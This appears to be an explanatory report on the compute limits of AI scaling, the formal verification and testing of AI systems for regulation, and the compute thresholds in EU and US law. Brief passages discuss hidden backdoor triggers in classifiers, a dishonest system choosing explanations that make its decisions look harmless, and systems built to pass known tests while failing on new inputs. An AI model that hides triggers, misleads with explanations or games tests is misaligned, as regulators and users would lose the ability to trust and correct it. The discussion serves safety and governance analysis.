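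Spending growth must therefore slow at some point. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment has recently grown 2.5-fold a year and computing per dollar 1.5-fold. If budgets stopped growing, computing would grow only 1.5-fold a year, and a fourfold increase would take 3.4 years instead of about one. This matches the forecast in the forum post *Slowdown After 2028* that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. In 2025 Epoch AI still considered growth to 2030 feasible, but its list of the most likely reasons for a slowdown included a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

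### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Even a company with unlimited money could not train an arbitrarily large model in three months. In each round of training, the chips process a batch of text and then adjust the model's parameters, and the next round uses the adjusted parameters. Within a round, each layer of the model depends on the output of the layer before it. Nearly all the arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, and engineers divide each multiplication among many chips.

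Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how far engineers can take this. One chip's share of a multiplication is like a cube with side *d*. The arithmetic grows with volume, *d*³, but the data the chip has to move grows with surface area, *d*².

1. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory. Arithmetic and data movement therefore take equally long when *d* is about 900.
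2. Suppose engineers now use eight times as many chips, so that each chip gets a cube with half the side.
3. Each chip has an eighth of the arithmetic to do but still has to move a quarter of the data.
4. Moving the data now takes twice as long as the arithmetic, so the chip's processor is idle half the time.

The links between chips are slower than a chip's own memory and cause the same problem when chips exchange intermediate results. Reading the training text adds little traffic, less than a megabyte a second according to *MLSYSIM* (2026). For a three-month run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the waste becomes serious above about 10²⁸ FLOP with ordinary networks and above about 10³⁰ FLOP with the fastest links already on sale. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would therefore need the faster links to be efficient.

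Beyond these points, extra chips still speed up training, but they are poor value. If the share of time chips spend working is inversely proportional to the cube root of their number, eight times as many chips do only four times as much work.

Delay sets a stricter limit. Starting a multiplication and passing on the result takes about 9 microseconds, however small the multiplication is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's typical model has 100 layers, each of which needs four multiplications in sequence per round, so a round takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. About 2.2 billion rounds fit into three months. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can learn from 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens in that time. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have 440 trillion parameters and take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Adding chips cannot raise this limit, because it does not shorten the 3.6 milliseconds.

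The limit is more than 40,000 times the size of the largest known training run, and the text would run out long before anyone reached it. The limit also depends on present designs. Cutting the delay to a tenth would allow ten times as many rounds, and so a model ten times as large trained on ten times as much text, which takes 100 times the computing. Larger batches would also raise the limit, until adding more text to a batch hardly improved each adjustment. Models with fewer, wider layers would help too, if they learned as well as present models do.

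Data centres can be far apart and still train a model together, because they can exchange results just once per round. The 2024 study modelled sites across the US linked by an 11,000-kilometre loop of cable. The signal delay would be 110 milliseconds per round, which allows up to 240 million rounds in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, that is enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

### Diminishing returns

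A larger training run reduces a model's error, but each further reduction takes more compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues that the reducible error, the part that larger models and more data can remove, is proportional to *C*^(−1/6), where *C* is training compute. Halving this error therefore takes 2⁶ = 64 times the compute.

| Training compute | Reducible error left | Cost at constant prices |
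|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $1 billion |
| 4 | 79% | $4 billion |
| 64 | 50% | $64 billion |
| 4,096 | 25% | $4.1 trillion |

(The corrected fit of the law gives a factor of about 50 instead of 64.) A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's and leave about 37% of that model's reducible error.

This error is only loosely related to useful abilities. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, rises more regularly with compute. From Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), so a fourfold increase adds about 9 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7. Because each further 9-point gain takes four times as much compute, steady progress requires continued exponential growth in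 budgets or exponential improvement in chips or algorithms.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also cite estimates of threefold a year for pretraining, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole training process. Genewein and colleagues multiply a threefold gain by the growth in investment and hardware to get about tenfold growth in "effective compute" each year. Without growth in investment, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and progress by this measure would continue at about 60% of its previous pace.

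That calculation assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, but Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many new methods help only in larger runs, slower growth in computing power would also slow the gains from algorithms. But researchers may have found such methods because they expected larger runs and looked for what would suit them. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods.

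### The cost of reinforcement learning and long answers

Since 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in his 2025 essay "How Well Does RL Scale?" that both methods need large increases in computing power to improve results. From OpenAI's published charts, he estimated that reinforcement learning compute must grow about 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Matching the gain from 100 times as much pretraining compute would take roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute or a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

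The first increases in reinforcement learning cost little because it was a tiny part of total training compute. By Grok 4, xAI was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, ten times as much reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Having the model reason for longer avoids this cost, but the developer pays for the extra reasoning every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once.

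Measured prices suggest that this burden is temporary. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of the yearly fall in the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score since 2023. One is five- to tenfold, and the other, by Luke Emberson of Epoch AI and David Roodman, is 13-fold. Competition between sellers explains part of the fall, so the cost of computing has probably fallen more slowly than the price.

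Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning can still be right, because these figures describe abilities that models already have. Each new improvement could cost more than the last even while earlier ones get cheaper. But his estimate is based on charts for a few early reasoning models, and companies have published little about how reinforcement learning scales.

The total cost also depends on how much people use the models. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. In May it had found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Companies may therefore have to ration their best models even as the price of each answer falls.

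### Would computing hold back AI researchers?

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, a company could run millions of them. They might then improve algorithms faster and faster without any new chips, which some people call a software-only intelligence explosion. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas in experiments. Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the explosion depends on how well thinking can replace those experiments.

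Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily computing and labour can replace each other in research. Suppose computing and labour start at one unit each, count equally and together produce one unit of research.

| | σ = 2 (good substitutes) | σ = 0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labour, same computing | 30 units | 1.98 units |
| Unlimited labour, same computing | No upper limit | 2 units |

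Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the past decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how each company's research computing per employee changed with the price of computing relative to wages. They had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, σ, was 2.58 when computing was measured in FLOP. It was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when computing was measured in experiments close to the size of the best current models. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

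Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing and a shrinking share on wages over the period, which explains both results. Measured per FLOP, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, so companies were shifting their spending towards the cheaper input, as buyers do when two inputs are good substitutes. But the best models grew faster than the price of a FLOP fell, so an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. By this measure, companies spent a growing share on computing even as it became more expensive, so they must have found it hard to replace.

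The right measure depends on whether small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. If they always did, researchers could test ideas with little computing power, and FLOP would be the better measure. Whitfill and Wu allow for some extrapolation from small experiments but assume that it does not improve over time. AI systems that extrapolated better than human researchers would get more out of the same chips.

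The data cannot settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing went into research, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute for every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 which implies that research used about nine times as much computing as final training. An error that stayed the same every year would not affect σ, but if the ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong. Some later work does not address this problem. For instance, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only when AI can replace human researchers and explicitly excludes shortages of computing.

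Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how strong the whole feedback loop is at present. Progress would accelerate without more people or chips if the product of three numbers exceeded 1:

- **Return to research:** how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. They set this at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- **Help from better models:** the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Capabilities Index.
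- **Effect of better algorithms:** about 6.5 points for each *e*-fold gain in efficiency, as for compute.

Help from better models would therefore have to make research more than about 15% (1/6.5) more productive for each additional point on the index.

To estimate how much each point actually raises productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself. They expect the effect of each point to grow as models improve.

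The observed 9% would exceed the threshold if algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else changed, because the threshold would fall to about 7%. However, a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, which would mean 2% to 4% per point. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

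Even if the result is favourable today, the acceleration might not last, because experiments could become the bottleneck once AI labour is plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies test this directly by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

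## What a law can require to be proved about an AI system

More computing power does not remove the limits that logic places on checking AI systems. Suppose a law allowed companies to release an AI system only after someone had proved that it would never cause harm. Whether anyone could comply would depend on exactly what they had to prove and what they were allowed to assume.

### Rice's theorem

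In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends the halting problem to almost every question about what programs do. It covers any property that depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the fact that no program can solve the halting problem. A program is harmful, in this proof, if some input makes it output "open the valve". Suppose that a checker, S, can always tell whether a program is harmful.

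1. Take any program X and any input Y.
2. Write a new program, W. Whatever its own input, W first runs X on Y and discards the result. It then outputs "open the valve".
3. If X stops on Y, W goes on to open the valve and is harmful. If X runs forever, W never outputs anything and is harmless.
4. S's verdict on W therefore settles whether X stops on Y. No program can do this for every X and Y, so S cannot exist.

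The same construction works for other properties. A program that runs forever without output either has the property or lacks it. If it has the property, W's last step is to imitate a program that lacks it, and vice versa.

The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence cannot be contained* by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, because no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether running the program will harm people. They accept that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets a specification) works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a system restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics or poverty.

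The result means that a legislator cannot create an office that judges every program correctly using one fixed procedure, though a proof about a particular program may still be possible.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem often does not apply, because people care about how a program works as well as what it outputs. A program that needs a year for every answer is hardly intelligent, and one that leaves secret data in its memory is not secure even if it never outputs the data. Fox concludes that it remains open whether an algorithm could decide if a machine is intelligent, moral or contained.

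This is right about Rice's theorem, but the halting problem can make harmlessness undecidable without that theorem. Suppose a program takes a whole number *n* and runs program X on input Y for *n* steps. If X has stopped by then, it outputs "open the valve", and otherwise it outputs "all is well". The program always finishes promptly, but it is harmless for every *n* only if X runs forever on Y. So no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is both fast and harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues also prove their main result directly from the halting problem. Fox's objection mainly affects their further claim that nobody could decide whether a machine is superintelligent.

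### Other kinds of impossibility

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 results and sort them by what causes the limit:

| Kind | Cause of the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Some questions are beyond any proof or algorithm | Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Working out people's preferences from their behaviour alone |
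| Induction | Many patterns fit the same experience | The no-free-lunch theorem |
| Trade-offs | Desirable properties conflict | Arrow's theorem on voting |
| Intractability | The solution takes too much time or memory | Learning some functions from examples |

The entries differ greatly in strength. The survey marks as unproven the claim that advanced AI is unexplainable, and notes that the proof that it is uncontrollable relies on degenerate, self-referential cases.

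The trade-offs matter for laws against discrimination. Suppose a bank's system flags 80% of the borrowers who will default and 10% of those who will not, in two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people will default, so the system flags 40 of them and 5 others, and 89% of its flags are right. In the second group only 20 will default, so the system flags 16 of them and 8 others, and 67% of its flags are right. When default rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, the bank cannot make both error rates and the share of correct flags equal across the groups, so it could not obey a law that required all three.

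Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. This is true if the guarantees must come from a single method that works for all systems, but regulators rarely need such a method.

### Proofs about one system

A regulator has to judge the program that a company wants to release. Suppose the program controls the pressure in a tank:

1. Read the pressure that the operator requests.
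2. If it is above 8 bar, set the pressure to 8 bar.
3. Otherwise, set it to the requested value.

The proof that this program never sets more than 8 bar has two cases and fits in two lines. Engineers have also verified much larger programs. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification. The proof was some 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years.

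Some individual programs are hard to prove correct. For example, a fire alarm could be programmed to run the Collatz procedure on the sensor's reading and sound only once the result reaches 1. Nobody can prove that this alarm will sound for every possible reading, because nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture. But a regulator can reject the alarm, and the developer can then delete the pointless step and resubmit the program.

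A law that permits only verified programs does not need a checker that can settle every case. The Linux operating system applies a similar rule to small programs that users load into its core. Its built-in checker rejects every program it cannot show to be safe, including some that are safe. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem implies that an error-free checker must leave open some cases that the people who trust it could settle.

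Developers can reduce the regulator's work by supplying a proof, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Computer scientists call this approach proof-carrying code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that a system required to have such proofs cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

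### Building systems so that a proof is possible

Nobody knows how to prove much about the full behaviour of a neural network with a trillion parameters. But Fox cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that people decide how to build AI systems.

A developer could let a neural network choose the requested pressure in the tank program, and the two-line proof would still hold, because it does not depend on where the request comes from. Researchers call a guard like the one in this program a shield. A shield works when a simple program can test each action beforehand, as with a pressure, a speed or a payment, but no simple program can test whether medical advice is misleading.

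### Finite machines

Real machines have finite memory and a deployed system accepts inputs of limited length, so in principle one could check every case. The problem is then decidable, but the checking can still take an impossible amount of work. Consider a program that takes a 128-bit code, encrypts a fixed 128-bit text with it, and opens a valve only if the result matches a stored value. If someone chose that value at random, the chance that some code opens the valve is about 63%. Trying every code would show whether one does, but this is as impractical as guessing an encryption key of that length, and there is no shortcut if the cipher is as secure as it seems.

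In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide a trigger in a classifier so that no efficient test of the classifier's outputs will find it.

Verification can be hard even when nobody is hiding anything. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. They still verified several properties of networks designed to prevent collisions between aircraft, but those networks had 300 neurons each, and language models are many millions of times larger.

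In 2025, Gabriel Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding undecidability by using only machines that always stop. This is not enough by itself, because the program that runs X for *n* steps always stops, yet no general method can decide whether such programs are harmless for every *n*. Limiting the possible inputs does make the question decidable. Gumbau Mezquita objects that no algorithm can verify a property across finite machines of every size, which follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. This matters little to a regulator who has one machine to approve, for whom the time needed to check it is the more serious obstacle.

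### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a program's outputs does not yet show that nobody will be hurt. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, propose to close this gap with:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
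- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

For the tank, the world model might be that the real pressure never exceeds the set pressure by more than 1 bar and that the tank withstands 10 bar. The specification is that the tank must not burst. The program never sets more than 8 bar, so the real pressure never exceeds 9 bar and the tank holds.

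Now suppose that rust has weakened the tank so that it bursts at 8.5 bar. The proof is still valid, but the tank may burst. Andrew Dickson makes this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that a proof is about symbols and that the hard part is showing that the symbols match the world. Many of the dangers people fear from AI involve biology or human behaviour, which nobody can model adequately. Someone would also have to measure the starting conditions precisely and keep inspecting the equipment.

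The history of seL4 supports Dickson. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as the model describes, but the model left out timing. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a family of attacks that can extract secrets from tiny differences in a processor's timing.

AI systems may make proofs easier to find, but this would not improve our models of how a patient will respond to a chatbot's advice. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes in children's lives, and their weak results suggest that such models are hard to build.

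A world model does not have to be complete. Engineers can assume a pressure tank withstands only 9.5 bar, have an inspector test it every year, and shut the system down if a sensor shows more than 9 bar. Bridges and aircraft depend on simplified models with similar margins. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore plausible for a system with a narrow set of actions and well-understood physics. For a general assistant that talks to millions of people, nobody has shown how to write the model or even the specification.

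### Systems that modify themselves

A proof about one version of a system may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into its successor. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will leave its safety status unchanged. One condition is that programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour. Whether an update changes a program's safety status then depends only on the program's behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies.

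Real updates need not satisfy this condition, because they can depend on how the code is written. The bigger problem is Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only systems that have stopped changing, which the paper calls narrow, can have a lasting certificate.

The theorem covers all programs, including unsafe ones, whereas a certificate starts from a version that someone has already found to be safe. This difference matters in Gumbau Mezquita's own example, where a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update removes every answer except the one for input 0. No updated program is safe, so anyone can correctly predict that the update will make a safe program unsafe.

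A certificate can also remain valid for a system that changes. Suppose the neural network in the tank program retrains itself every night but cannot alter the guard. The network's behaviour may keep changing forever, but the program will never set more than 8 bar. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if developers restrict the permitted changes, and counts this as a loss of some capacity for self-improvement. In this example, the system loses only the ability to alter the guard. A chatbot that no longer learns may still handle an enormous range of tasks, so it is misleading to call every unchanging system narrow.

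The paper also argues that adding AI supervisors does not help, because any adequate supervisor of a general AI would be a general AI that nobody can certify. The guard on the tank is a counterexample for a single, precise property. The argument is stronger for properties such as honesty, which a simple program cannot test.

If a system updates itself while running, the new version acts before anyone has checked it. A law can prevent this by requiring the old version to stay in use until the new one has passed the check.

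### How simple an explanation can be

Some laws require explanations instead of proofs. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler program that imitates the model, and measures a program's complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. An explanation shorter than the shortest program for the model must be wrong for some input, because otherwise it would be an even shorter program for the model.

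For a model *f*, let κ(δ) be the smallest complexity of any explanation whose error is at most δ. A rule that demands a complexity of at most *k* and an error of at most δ is impossible to satisfy if

*k* < κ(δ)

A regulator therefore cannot choose any simplicity and any accuracy at once and expect every model to comply.

A model that answers yes or no based on a form with 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible inputs. If a coin toss had determined the answer to each form, almost certainly no explanation of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, would be right for more than 52% of the forms. Useful models are far more regular. For example, the sentence "The model rejects everyone with an income below €30,000 and accepts everyone else" might describe a lender's model correctly in 99% of cases.

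Length is also only a rough measure of how hard something is to understand. The Collatz program is baffling despite being short, and people can easily use a long railway timetable.

An explanation of a single decision can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model. Rao offers a proof that the complexity of such an explanation grows only logarithmically with the size of the region around the case. The proof works if one answer is accurate enough for the whole region, but for larger regions that need different answers, it leaves out the space needed to store them. Even without this proof, some decisions clearly have simple explanations. For example, "The bank would have accepted you with €2,000 more income" is short and exact, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model again.

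A regulator can test an explanation of an AI system's decision by using it to predict the system's answers in other cases. Such tests are important because many simple explanations can fit the same decision. Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that a dishonest system could choose whichever one makes the decision look harmless.

Rao suggests that current regulation sometimes demands the impossible, and discusses Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 13 does not limit the length of explanations or require them to match the model in every case, so it does not demand explanations that are both simple and exact. A law that required "full" explanations that anyone could understand would make that demand, which would be impossible to meet for many complex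 models.

### Which wordings can work

| Legal requirement | Can developers or regulators meet it? |
|---|---|
| One procedure must correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless | No |
| The developer must prove that the system will never harm anyone | Not without assumptions about the world, which the proof cannot confirm |
| Explanations must fit on one page and match the model in every case | Not for many complex models |
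| The controller must never set more than 8 bar | Yes, with a guard |
| The system must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases of its intended use, with 95% confidence | Yes, if it is good enough, by random testing |
| The developer must repeat the tests before releasing an update | Yes |

For a required failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 random test cases without a failure are enough. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of passing them all would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer must not know the cases in advance, because, as Gumbau Mezquita shows, a system designed around a known set of tests can pass every one and fail on the next input. Even hidden tests provide little evidence about how a system handles inputs that an attacker chooses, and they are unlikely to reveal a secret trigger.

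Testing alone cannot show that a system's failure rate is very low. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Manufacturers therefore combine tests with analysis and independent backups. AI developers cannot get the same benefit by running two copies of one model, because both copies make the same mistakes.

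A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. British safety law also commonly requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which they can do without proving that no accident will ever happen. The weakness of a safety case is that someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable and whether the argument is sound.

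Laws can also require developers to monitor systems after release, report incidents and withdraw a version that exceeds an agreed error rate. Monitoring and incident reports can reveal faults that tests and safety cases missed, but they help only if the harm is visible and people can still stop the system in time.

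## Compute thresholds, forecasts and regulatory planning

Audits, safety cases and incident reports take time and money, so lawmakers have to decide which AI developers must provide them. The European Union and several American states have tied these duties to a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law applies. A fixed threshold works only while the models that worry lawmakers need at least that much compute, so setting one requires a forecast of how much compute those models will need.

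### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Act assumes that developers should know in advance that they will cross its compute threshold, because training takes considerable planning.

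Computing on this scale is also expensive. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. To finish in three months, the developer needs around 32,000 chips. A developer would not cross the threshold by accident, and most start-ups and universities stay far below it.

The 10²⁶ threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Qureshi (2024), in *Compounding Intelligence*, notes that companies had to notify the government of any larger training run, and that the threshold was 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but several states have since adopted the 10²⁶ threshold.

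### The current rules

The EU's main threshold is ten times lower. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of July 2026). Its developer must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a loss of control over the model. The developer can contest this classification, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine which models the Commission considers general-purpose.

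Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

California, New York and Illinois all set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In California's law, SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

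The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two tests. The original bill combined the compute threshold with a training cost of over $100 million, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that lawmakers later switched to California's definition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the definitions in all three states "materially identical". The engrossed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

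| | EU | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the strictest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Review of the rules | When necessary | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |

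The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Under the state laws, a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and have only the lighter duties. A company with $50 billion in revenue that never trains a model with more than 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP has no duties.

### How a threshold ages

Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that training algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year. The following table gives the compute needed in later years, at those rates, to match what 10²⁵ FLOP achieves today.

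| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

At the faster rate, the compute needed for such a model would fall below the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP within three years. The rates are uncertain, and one estimate for small models is only 1.5-fold a year. Even at that rate, the model would need only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, less than a third of the higher threshold.

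The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Grok 4's run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the EU's threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed the higher American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

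These two trends require opposite changes to the threshold, depending on its purpose. To catch every model with a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold threefold each year. To catch only the most advanced models, they would have to raise it fourfold each year. Starting from 10²⁵, the first threshold would be 3.7 × 10²³ after three years and the second 6.4 × 10²⁶, over 1,700 times as high, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

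The EU and California have mostly chosen the second. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year how to keep the state's definition at the frontier. California's legislators acknowledged the gap this leaves, writing in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that this may require another law.

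The Commission has a legal duty to amend the EU's threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. The July text still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

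### Computing that the thresholds miss

All four laws count training compute and leave out inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer questions. Toby Ord roughly estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute has about the same effect as 100 times as much pretraining compute. If so, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶ on the few questions for which someone was willing to pay for very long reasoning.

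Watson adds in *Beyond Compute* that users can make a modest model much more capable after its release by giving it tools, letting it check its own work or running several copies together. Compute thresholds can also miss specialised systems, since biological design tools such as AlphaFold need far less computing than a leading language model.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers, is harder to classify. Training a student model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of such answers takes only 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the larger model's training compute also counts toward the student's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge. A company that trains both models can apply this rule, but one that collects answers from a competitor's public service may not know how much compute went into the competitor's model, since most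 developers keep that figure secret.

The American laws cover fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" of an earlier model, but their definitions do not mention distillation. A court might have to decide whether a student model that is trained from scratch is a modification of its teacher.

EU rules leave a further gap for companies that adapt someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these companies take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Someone could therefore use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to retrain a model for cyberattacks without becoming its provider, if the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule protects the many small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes, but the amount of compute used for retraining is a poor measure of how dangerous the resulting model is.

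### Is a crude filter good enough?

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for fixed thresholds to work. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year with more than 20 times as many parameters. By the usual formula for estimating training compute, Llama also took about a fifth as much. Hooker recommended that any threshold adjust over time and that regulators combine compute with other measures of risk.

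Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure, but they defend it in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as a first filter. They think regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, then use tests of each model's abilities to decide which precautions it needs. They doubt that any other measure is as easy to apply before a model exists.

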